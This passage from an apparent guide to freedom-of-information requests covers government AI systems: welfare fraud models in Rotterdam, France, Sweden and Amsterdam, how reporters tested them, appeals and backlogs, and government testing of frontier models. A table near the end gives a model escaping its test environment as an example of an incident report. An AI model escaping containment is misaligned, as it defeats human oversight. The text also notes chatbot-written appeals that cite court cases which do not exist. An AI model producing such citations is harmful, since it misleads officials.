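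Requests to federal agencies have led to lawsuits. In the summer of 2025 the legal campaign group Democracy Forward sent five requests to four agencies about their use of AI. One asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for AI inputs and outputs connected with a plan to make some civil servants easier to dismiss. According to the complaint, as described in Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus*, OPM was using AI to summarise public comments on the plan. The inputs and outputs would help show whether the summaries were accurate.

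Democracy Forward sued on 1 October 2025. In their January 2026 answer (OPM, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2026), the agencies admitted that they had not decided any of the five requests when the group sued. They denied breaking the law and argued that the requests might be too vague or burdensome. The answer does not mention any released records.

The War Horse, a non-profit military news organisation, asked the Department of Defense on 31 July 2026 how senior officials use generative AI. It sued on 15 September, having received no records, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). The outlet wants to know, among other things, whether officials have typed classified information into commercial chatbots. The department could withhold any such prompts as classified,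 but it might still be able to release the number of incidents and its rules for preventing them.

Both suits began because agencies had missed deadlines, so these opening documents do not settle whether an exemption covers chatbot logs.

### Tests never run and drafts never kept

FOI law can't make a department test its model, and it can't recover a draft that software has deleted. For example, Axon, an American company that makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes a first version of a police report from a camera's audio. The officer edits it and submits the result. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used records requests to investigate the program and found that it did not keep the original draft. Requesters can obtain the final report, but they can't tell which words came from the software or which mistakes the officer corrected.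 A defence lawyer has the same problem when an officer's testimony differs from the report.

California passed a law in 2025 to close this gap. Police agencies there must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, and the report must disclose the use of AI. The law does not guarantee that the public will see the drafts, since California's exemption for police investigations may still apply, but courts and defendants can demand them because agencies have to keep them.

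Tests that were never done are harder to deal with, because officials may not know what they have failed to measure. Schofield told MPs that the DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Its estimate of losses for 2024–25 therefore ranged from nothing to £60 million, and a freedom of information request cannot produce a more exact figure.

A "not held" reply can still help someone bring a legal challenge. British public bodies must have due regard to equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never trying to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical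 Laboratory to test the software, and the results came out in 2023. The lawsuit could achieve more than a request because the equality duty applied whether or not any record existed.

Existing rules require some of these records, but few require all the information a requester needs:

| Rule | Records it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | An impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data | No general duty to publish it or to include error rates |
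| British equality duty | Due regard to the effects on different groups | In England, no duty to write a separate assessment |
| US federal AI memo of April 2025 | Testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses | Agencies can grant themselves waivers |
| EU AI Act | Test documentation from suppliers of high-risk systems; users must keep logs for at least six months | Taking effect in stages; six months may be too short |

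Six months is a short time to keep logs because people often learn about a system late. Suppose the council's model flags a tenant in January and her benefit stops in March. She reads about the model in a newspaper in September and asks for her score. By then the council could have lawfully deleted the log under a six-month rule, and her request would fail.

Keeping all logs forever would create other problems. Logs contain personal data, which data protection law forbids organisations to keep longer than necessary, and the longer logs are kept, the longer they are at risk of theft. Staff who know that managers keep every prompt may also switch to a chatbot on their own phones, where the office has no log. The council could avoid much of this by keeping each claim's score, the model version and the caseworker's decision until the claimant's time to appeal has run out, and deleting the rest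 sooner. It could keep anonymous totals for longer, so that researchers could still calculate error rates after the individual records had been deleted.

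## Testing a system from released files

A requester who obtains a working model can run it on data about real or invented people and see whom it flags. Very few have managed this. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* did it with Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and published the results in March 2023.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to give each of its about 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. The consultancy Accenture built the model, and city staff later took it over. Each year, investigators typically looked into the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some people only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

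### How the reporters got the files

Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that it and its partners made more than 100 FOI requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam handed over a complete model. The table draws on Lighthouse Reports' published methodology and on Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the *WIRED* article.

| Material | How the reporters got it |
|---|---|
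| Code used to train the model, list of variables, performance evaluations, data scientists' handbook | The city released them in response to the first request |
| Descriptions of the variables | The city added them during a year of negotiation |
| The trained model file | The city released it after months of negotiation, when it faced possible court action |
| Training data | The city refused, then sent it by accident |
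| Whether each person in the data had broken the rules | The city refused |

Officials released training data by accident while trying to be helpful. They had withheld the data on privacy grounds but sent charts showing how each variable was distributed. The charts came as a web page whose source code contained the underlying rows of data. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam reported the mistake to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters took legal advice and decided to keep it in a secure place until they had published. European data protection law has exemptions for journalism that an ordinary requester may not be able to use.

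American requesters usually get much less. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes requests by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, about a fraud detection program called Fraudcaster. Some agencies released contracts that required the supplier to deliver validation tests. When the group asked for the results, agencies stonewalled or called them confidential, so the group did not learn whether the program had passed.

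### The model and its training data

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts a person using up to nine questions, such as whether they are female, and then assigns a value. The training program builds 500 trees in turn, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combines their values into a score. The model uses 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and 54 judgements by caseworkers.

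The files revealed some faults before anyone ran the model. Caseworkers could write comments about a recipient, but the program recorded only whether they had written anything. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". About half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what 0 meant.

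The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, compared with around 21 percent of recipients the city checked at random. The label did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form.

The city had chosen some of these people at random, some from anonymous tips, and some through campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all men in one postcode. The model may therefore have learned whom investigators tended to check. The reporters could not test for this because the city would not say how it had selected each person.

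The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was still the variable the model relied on most, and the youngest people got the highest scores.

### Changing one trait at a time

The reporters first counted how many of the real men and women in the training data scored in the riskiest 10 percent. This shows which group the model flags more often, but not whether gender is the reason, because the women might also be younger. So they also made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, left the other traits unchanged, and scored both.

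They had to do this for everyone because the same trait can affect two people's scores differently. Suppose the council in the earlier example uses a model with only two trees. Every claim starts at 50 points, and the council investigates those that score above 70.

1. Has the claimant moved in the past year? If yes, add 12. If no, subtract 5.
2. Does the claimant have children? If no, add nothing. If yes, add 2 if a partner lives with them and 10 if not.

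Ana and Ben have both moved recently. Ana has a child and Ben does not.

| Claimant | Score with a partner | Score without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 + 12 + 2 = 64 | 50 + 12 + 10 = 72 |
| Ben | 50 + 12 + 0 = 62 | 50 + 12 + 0 = 62 |

If Ana's partner moves out, the council will investigate her, but the same change doesn't affect Ben's score. A tester who tried only Ben would wrongly conclude that the model ignores relationships. Testing a whole file of claims gives an average effect. If 80 of 1,000 claims score above 70 when everyone has a partner, and 120 do when nobody has one, living without a partner makes an investigation 1.5 times as likely.

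Some traits can't be changed alone, since a parent, for example, must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in Rotterdam's code and data. The method can also produce combinations of traits that few real people have, such as a parent over 60 with a very young child. To check their results, the reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data, which are invented records that statistically resemble the real ones, and got mostly similar results. A requester who can't get real records could ask an office for synthetic ones.

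### What the Rotterdam tests found

Language had one of the largest effects on whom the model flagged. The model did not use ethnicity, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. When the reporters changed everyone's data to show poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they changed it to show good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group.

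The results for parents show why both tests were necessary. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as other people to be in the high-risk group. But when the reporters changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the difference came from traits that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Deleting the parenthood variables would therefore have left most of the difference in place.

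The reporters also built profiles of typical recipients. They started with a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his traits step by step until he matched "Sara", an invented single mother. In this ranking, 30,000 was the riskiest place, and people ranked above about 27,000 were likely to be investigated.

| Change | Places moved towards investigation | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
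| Is a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The last change took her past the cutoff. A second profile, "Yusef", an Arabic-speaking migrant who shares a flat, passed it after five changes. These ranks are approximate because the reporters did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients, so they generated a list from the average and spread that the city gave them. Making the changes in another order could also alter how many places each one adds.

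According to internal documents, the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find violations in 21 percent of cases, the model would find them in about 32 percent, so roughly two thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing", a harsher assessment than the one in the internal documents.

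The reporters could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women or people who spoke Dutch poorly than about others, because the city had refused to release the outcomes they needed.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, had insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model, and now considered the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It defended the aim of catching changes in people's circumstances before they ran up large debts to the city. It was working on a replacement but declined to share details.

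The city had already paused the model that year. According to the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had found that recipients could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is therefore wrong to attribute the suspension to the 2023 investigation.

### Investigations with different files

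Journalists have tested three other welfare systems with different material.

| System | What the investigators had | What they could conclude | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model file and training data without outcomes | How each trait changes a score, and which groups score higher | Whether the model is wrong more often about some groups |
| French family benefits fund | Code and weights of retired versions | How each trait changes a score | Which groups the fund flags most often in practice |
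| Swedish social insurance agency | Results of past investigations, but no code | Which groups the agency wrongly flagged more often | Which inputs caused the difference |
| Amsterdam | Code, model, and totals from tests that the city ran for them | Error rates for each group, before and during live use | Whether the city's totals were correct |

The French fund (CNAF) scores more than 13 million households. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains that the newspaper *Le Monde* obtained the full code of the two retired versions, which the fund used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020. In the version then in use, the fund had replaced most variable names with labels such as "variable_1". The reporters therefore tested the 2014 version, a logistic regression with 33 variables. Its formula turns the total of a household's weights, *x*, into a score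 between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The reporters treated 0.6 as the threshold for an investigation. A household with a score of 0.52 has a total of 0.08, and a score of 0.6 needs a total of 0.41, so a single trait that adds 0.33 is enough to reach the threshold. The date of the last email to the fund could add that much. Households that had emailed within two months scored lower, those that last emailed three or four months ago scored higher, and after five months the score fell again.

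Without data on real households, the reporters had to build profiles from the code. The profile for people who worked and received disability benefits had an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for families with a stable income. The reporters calculated each average from the lowest and highest totals a profile could reach, as if every total in between were equally common. The averages show which profile the weights tend to score higher, but real families with those traits may score quite differently.

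Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to flag parents' claims for time off with a sick child, and refused to explain how the model worked. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead obtained results from 2017 that the Inspectorate for Social Security had collected for an audit. In November 2024 they reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree, and wrongly flagged them more often. They could not say which variables were responsible. When an agency refuses a request, the requester can check whether the agency's supervisory body has the data.

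### Amsterdam's tests on request

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications deserved investigation. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 variables, none of them gender, nationality or age. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in January 2023, the city complied at once.

It could not legally share applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only totals. This took eight months. The totals showed how often each version of the model was right and wrong about each group. For the first version, they gave these results:

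| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not merit investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot produce equal results for them on every measure. These percentages may themselves reflect prejudice, because they depend on caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

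Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. The difference almost disappeared in tests. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the trial ran from June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register lists April to July.

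In live use, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it in November 2023. Nobody could have predicted these results from the model file, and even the earlier tests on real applications had shown the opposite bias.

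Because the reporters chose their own tests, they found a problem that the city had not looked for. The model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the retraining had made this worse. The city's own measurements before the trial had shown that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After dropping the model, the city went back to relying on these caseworkers.

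Remote testing depends on trusting the city, which could invent its totals. The reporters saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But when officials reran parts of their own analysis, they could not fully reproduce it. A requester who proposes this method should ask the office to save the exact data and code behind each total.

### Where these tests go wrong

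The released version of a system may differ from the one used in a particular case. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70 percent of the variables in the version the reporters tested were also in the 2017–2018 version. Someone the city investigated in 2018 therefore cannot be sure that the findings apply to them.

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other groups challenged the fund's scoring in France's highest administrative court. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). That month the fund replaced the model and published the new one's code. By then it had released the versions before and after the model in use when the groups sued, but the groups were still asking for that model's full code, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). Some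 earlier findings no longer apply under the new model. It excludes data on how people contact the fund, so the date of an email should no longer affect anyone's score.

A disparity may not be visible in a system's code without data on the population. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the new model's variables and weights, and nationality is not among them. But according to La Quadrature du Net, an internal study found that households with a non-EU national were over-represented among the highest 5 percent of scores. Other variables must produce this difference. CNAF argued in court that the study, which its own statisticians wrote, was not reliable.

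Staff may also ignore a score, or act on it only in extreme cases. The French reporters chose 0.6 as their threshold because 89 percent of the households that the model flagged had at least that score. The fund may still flag only a minority of households above 0.6. In 2024 it made 166,000 checks based on the model, enough to cover only about 1.2 percent of households. A family whose score rises from 0.52 to 0.61 may therefore see little change if many others score higher.

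CNAF says a high score does not automatically lead to a check, because inspectors also consider other information and plan visits to reduce travel. But according to minutes of its ethics committee, quoted by La Quadrature du Net, inspectors check almost all households with the top 1 percent of scores. To find out how much a score matters, a requester can ask how many people were in each score band and how many of them staff checked.

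Even good records of checks are hard to interpret without a comparison. The French fund told reporters that 35 percent of the households its model had flagged since 2019 had to repay money, and that it owed money to another 17 percent. It did not supply results for random checks from the same years, so nobody outside the fund could tell how much the model helped. It also did not break the figures down by group.

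The fund has since promised to compare its new model with random selection and with a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money. It also plans to measure which groups its inspectors check most often. It says it will share the results with its ethics committee, so requesters now have specific records to ask for.

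## Appealing a refusal, and how long it takes

Rotterdam released its trained model only when it faced possible court action. Most people whose requests are refused have cheaper options to try before going to court. They can narrow the request, press for a partial release, ask the public body to reconsider or complain to a regulator.

### Narrowing, partial release and internal review

Narrowing the request is usually the quickest option, and the obvious one when officials have refused because of cost. British central government bodies fully or partly refused 7,657 requests received between January and March 2026, 29 percent of them because of the cost limit, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Showing on appeal that a cost estimate was too high could take a year. A new request for one year of error rates instead of five should get an answer within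 20 working days, and it will cover any tests that staff have finished since the first request. The requester can still appeal the original refusal while waiting.

When officials withhold a whole document, it makes sense to press for a partial release. Complete refusals are fairly unusual in the United States. When federal agencies decided requests by applying the exemptions in the year to September 2025, they released everything in 19 percent of cases, part of the records in 75 percent and nothing in 6 percent, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Many of those requests came from immigrants who wanted their own files, so the odds may be worse for someone asking about a fraud model. But officials who black out a 40-page evaluation should at least be able to explain why they can't release its date, headings and tables.

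Requesting an internal review takes one email. In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 28 percent of reviews in British central government wholly or partly overturned the refusal. He blames the incentives of FOI officers, some of whom fear trouble if they release information but face little criticism if a colleague later reverses a refusal. The best review requests are short. They name the exemption, explain which part of the legal test officials haven't met, and quote anything the government has already published about the system.

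### Regulators, tribunals and courts

The table shows the next steps in four countries. The American averages come from the Department of Justice and the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2026), which mediates between requesters and federal agencies.

| Route | Cost to the requester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK: internal review | Free | Usually 20 working days, 40 at most under the regulator's guidance |
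| UK: Information Commission | Free | More than nine months before an ordinary complaint reaches a case officer |
| UK: First-tier Tribunal | No fee; a lawyer is optional | Under a year in Elsbury's case |
| US: appeal to the agency | Free | 94 days on average, against a legal limit of 20 working days |
| US: mediation by OGIS | Free | 99 percent of cases closed within 90 days |
| US: federal lawsuit | About $400 to file, plus any lawyer | Months to years; more than eight years for the food stamp data |
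| Netherlands: formal objection | Free | 6 weeks, or 12 with an advisory committee, plus a possible 6 |
| Netherlands: district court | About €200 for an individual | Often a year or more |
| Spain: Council of Transparency | Free | 3 months by law; BOSCO took about five from request to decision |
| Spain: courts | A lawyer, and possibly the other side's costs | More than six years for BOSCO, across three courts |

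The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can order disclosure, but its queue is growing. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) puts the wait at nine months. In May 2026 Miller reported that the ICO expected the wait to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year, against a target of 12 weeks. Priority complaints are supposed to reach an officer within four weeks, so it is worth explaining why a case is urgent, for example because a system is stopping people's benefits.

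A minister gave a much more encouraging figure in March 2026, saying that the average time to close a complaint had fallen from 134 days in 2021/22 to 76 days (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Information*, 2026). Both figures can be correct, because the average covers only closed complaints. Staff can probably close many complaints quickly, such as those about a late reply. A dispute over an exemption may wait for months, and it doesn't affect the average until someone closes it.

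The tribunal is a realistic option for requesters who lose at the regulator. The ICO successfully defended 239 of 322 tribunal cases in 2025/26, so about a quarter of appeals changed its decision at least in part. Public authorities bring some of these appeals, so requesters did not win all of the other 83.

American requesters must usually appeal to the agency before suing, but they can go straight to court if the agency misses its deadline. If they sue, a judge can set a timetable, and the government may have to pay the legal fees of a requester who substantially wins. The federal Office of Government Information Services (OGIS) can't order anyone to release a record. Some states have a system closer to Britain's. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records, for instance, can order disclosure and normally has 30 days to decide an appeal.

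Dutch law is particularly useful when a public body doesn't answer a request. Once the body's deadline has passed, the requester can send a formal notice, wait two weeks and ask a court to set a new deadline, with a penalty for each day the body misses it. This forces a decision, though it may be a refusal.

Complaining to Spain's Council of Transparency is free, and the council has ruled against ministries, as it partly did over BOSCO. But if it doesn't decide within three months, the law treats the complaint as rejected. Either side can take a decision to court. Civio found that Spain, Italy and Germany give authorities the longest time in Europe to answer requests, so appeals there also tend to start late.

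### How a court tests secrecy

A requester who challenges an exemption has to argue about a document they have never read. Robert Vaughn, an American law professor, had this problem when he requested government evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington told the government to itemise what it was withholding and justify each part, in what lawyers now call a Vaughn index.

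If the council in the earlier example were a US federal agency and a requester sued it for records on its fraud model, its index might contain either kind of entry below.

| Record | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, 14 pages | "Internal deliberations, Exemption 5" | "Pages 1–9, test results, released. Pages 10–14, advice of 3 March on whether to raise the threshold, written before the decision of 1 May, Exemption 5" |
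| Supplier's report, 30 pages | "Confidential business information, Exemption 4" | "Pages 4–6, method for choosing inputs, which the supplier has not published and competitors could copy, Exemption 4. Remainder released" |

The requester can check the useful entries and point out, for example, that the supplier has already described its method at a conference. An index also helps a requester who loses, who can use its titles and dates in the next request. But agencies normally prepare an index only after a requester sues, and an agency that gives a Glomar response avoids preparing one, because listing the records would confirm that they exist.

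American judges can also read the disputed records in private. In 1974, after the Supreme Court had ruled that judges could not inspect classified records, Congress made clear that they could. But judges don't have to read the records, and they often accept officials' sworn statements instead, especially on national security.

British tribunals routinely read the withheld material, and they may also hear an authority's evidence in a closed session, without the requester or the requester's lawyer. The Court of Appeal approved this practice in 2014, in a case about companies that had applied for licences to export goods to Iran. The panel normally gives the requester a summary of the session, but it may leave out the facts the requester most needs to answer. Even requesters who win may not see all of the tribunal's reasoning. Part of the reasoning in Elsbury's favour, for example, is in a confidential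 annex.

Private inspection works better for a briefing than for a model. A judge can tell whether a memo contains advice to a minister, but not whether 500 decision trees use a flat-share as a sign of foreign birth. In the sham marriage case, Reuben Binns gave expert evidence for the requester without access to the withheld criteria, while the tribunal members, who had the criteria, had no independent expert to test them.

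Courts could close that gap by appointing an expert to read the material in confidence. In 1988 the appeals court in Washington allowed a judge to appoint a specialist with security clearance to sample a large set of classified documents. In 2021 a New Jersey court let a murder defendant's experts examine the source code of a DNA analysis program under a confidentiality order, though that was a criminal case and he needed the code to contest evidence against him. In an FOI case, an expert could tell the court which inputs a dishonest claimant could manipulate, so that officials could release the others. Someone would have to pay for the work, and the public would still have to trust a conclusion it couldn't check.

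### Backlogs

US federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the year to September 2025, 14 percent more than in the previous year. At the end of that year, 339,671 requests were past their legal deadline, up 27 percent. The backlog of appeals more than doubled, to 11,652. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests and had half of the overdue ones, so the national totals are a poor guide to the wait at other agencies.

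Simple requests took 49 days on average. The Department of Education averaged 171 days for them, according to the lawyer Adam Marshall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Complex requests typically involve many records or several offices, and about a quarter of those that agencies completed had taken more than 100 days. A request for a model's contract, assessments and test results will probably count as complex.

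Staff cuts are part of the explanation. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that the number of full-time FOI staff across 25 large agencies fell by 16 percent in a year. The Department of Education lost more than half of its FOI staff, and its backlog grew by 84 percent. The National Science Foundation increased its FOI staff from five to eight and cut its backlog from 784 requests to 220. But the Treasury lost 39 percent of its FOI staff, and its backlog barely changed. At the Office of Personnel Management, one of the agencies Democracy Forward sued over AI records, the backlog rose from 212 to 1,652 although the FOI office lost only one of its 12 staff.

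The delays show little sign of easing. The White House budget office has said that it would rather hire immigration officers than FOI staff, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit*. The same paper mentions a request to the FBI with an estimated reply date of 2031. Requesters also have to check their email while they wait. In August 2025 the Department of Energy asked everyone who had filed a request before October 2024 to confirm that they still wanted an answer, and planned to close the requests of anyone who didn't confirm (Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025)).

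In Britain the worst delays come after the refusal. Central government bodies answered 89 percent of requests on time in early 2026, counting permitted extensions. But the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 10,713 FOI complaints in 2025/26, according to its *Performance overview*. The overview gives the increase from the year before as 45 percent. The ICO's quarterly report gives it as 40 percent, and shows open cases rising from 1,493 to 3,505. Scotland has its own commissioner, who received 1,084 appeals, up 83 percent, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). Requesters there won at least partly in 77 percent of decisions.

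The Dutch figures are older and cover requests made under the law that the Woo replaced. A study of ministries by the Open State Foundation and another research group, published in January 2022, found that an answer took 161 days on average, nearly three times the legal maximum. The Woo shortened the deadline, but that does not by itself make officials answer faster.

British queues may grow further because the government wants to end the rule that makes English councils publish payments above £500. Miller expects people to file requests for the same data instead. Anyone trying to identify a council's AI suppliers would have to wait for information that is now online.

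### AI in requests and searches

Chatbots are probably adding to the delays, though nobody has measured by how much. About 12 percent of people in an ICO poll said they had made a request because a chatbot suggested it. Between two surveys of FOI officers, the estimated share of requests written with AI rose from 5 to 11 percent. That is too small to explain a rise in complaints of 40 percent or more by itself, unless chatbot users complain much more often than others. They may well, because a chatbot can turn a refusal letter into an appeal within seconds. In *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help*, MuckRock, which helps Americans file requests, describes appeals that cite court cases that don't exist. Officials have to check each citation, so everyone else waits longer.

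Agencies are also trying AI to speed up their work. Marshall sees little danger in using it to acknowledge requests or remove duplicate documents. He wants agencies to measure whether an AI search tool shortens the wait. He notes that the Department of Justice has issued no guidance on such tools, although an advisory subcommittee called for it in 2024.

Better search could especially help people who ask about AI systems. A keyword search for "algorithm" misses a memo about "the new prioritisation tool", but a language model might find it. However, staff may not notice what the software misses. Suppose 100 of an office's 50,000 emails are about the fraud model, and the search finds 60 of them. If staff check 500 of the rejected emails at random, they will probably find none of the 40 missing ones and conclude that the search worked.

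Nearly 30 percent of the US requests that agencies closed ended with a finding of no records. A requester who appeals such a finding can ask which tool and search terms officials used and which folders they searched. It helps to name a document that the search should have found, such as an assessment listed in a public register, because a search that missed it probably missed others.

### Delay and the life of a system

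Elsbury waited about 20 months from request to ruling, and the same route would probably take longer now. A requester would wait two and a half years if the first answer took a month, the review another month, the regulator's queue 16 months, the investigation three months and the tribunal nine.

Some systems stay in use for as long as an appeal takes. The French family benefits fund used one version of its risk model for four years and the next for six, so a 30-month appeal could have ended while the disputed version was still in use. But Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and Amsterdam's live trial ended within months. Language models change even faster. If a council's supplier replaced the model behind a drafting tool every four months, caseworkers would use five versions in the time Elsbury waited, and about 21 in the seven years BOSCO took.

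Once a system has been updated, its old prompt or model settings are mainly of historical interest, and its old error rate is a weak guide to how well the current version works. But a tenant needs that old error rate if the old version led the council to stop her benefit. Contracts also keep their value, because they often run for years and suppliers reuse their terms with other customers. Evidence of how officials made decisions stays useful too. If managers launched the first version without testing it, a journalist has good reason to ask what they did before launching later versions. A legal precedent lasts longest, and Civio is already using the BOSCO ruling to seek other programs.

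The case for secrecy can also weaken over time, as it did for the retired French models. But British tribunals judge the public interest as it stood when the authority refused the request, so a model's retirement during an appeal does not affect their decision. A new request requires officials to weigh the public interest again, this time with the model retired.

It therefore makes sense to continue the appeal while requesting the current version's records every year. Anyone appealing over logs should also ask the public body in writing to preserve them, because a dispute as long as BOSCO's would outlast most deletion schedules.

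## Requests about government review of frontier models

Governments also hold records about AI systems they do not run. Officials in several countries test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often before the developer releases them. A government may refuse a request for these records on three grounds at once: national security, commercial confidentiality and the protection of internal advice.

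### What governments hold

| Record | Example | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | The terms on which officials may test a model before its release | US Commerce Department; UK technology department |
| Test results | How well a model finds and exploits flaws in software | The same departments; the US National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Incident reports | A developer's account of a model that escaped its test environment | California's Office of Emergency Services; the European Commission |
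| Decisions on early access | Emails naming the companies that may use a model before everyone else | The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) |

In the United States, a request's chances depend on which agency receives it. Exemption 3 of the US Act covers information that another statute protects, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. The Commerce Department has no such general protection, so it is the better agency to ask about a test that both took part in. The Act does not cover the president's closest advisers, but it does cover ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), although both are part of the White House.

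The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Requesters should find out what legal form each agreement takes. Federal laboratories often work with companies under a "cooperative research and development agreement", which allows the government to withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

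The department does this testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has published some of its findings, including a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. In June 2026, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models.

An instruction not to publish CAISI's reports doesn't exempt them from disclosure, so they remain open to requests. The best reports to request may be those on Chinese models with downloadable weights. CAISI can test these models without the developer's help, so the results contain little that a company supplied in confidence, and Exemption 4 should rarely apply. CAISI's earlier publications also make it harder to argue that every test result is dangerous to release. If a request covered an unreleased American model,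 the developer would probably object, and officials might classify the results.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things:

1. A classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
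2. A voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it, and help to choose "trusted partners" that receive it early.

Only the first is classified under the order. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended two models worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new models to vetted partners. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) recounts these events and describes the directive as the first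 use of export controls for such a purpose.

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. The official added that even if things were unclassified, the White House would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so even the companies were relying largely on memory.

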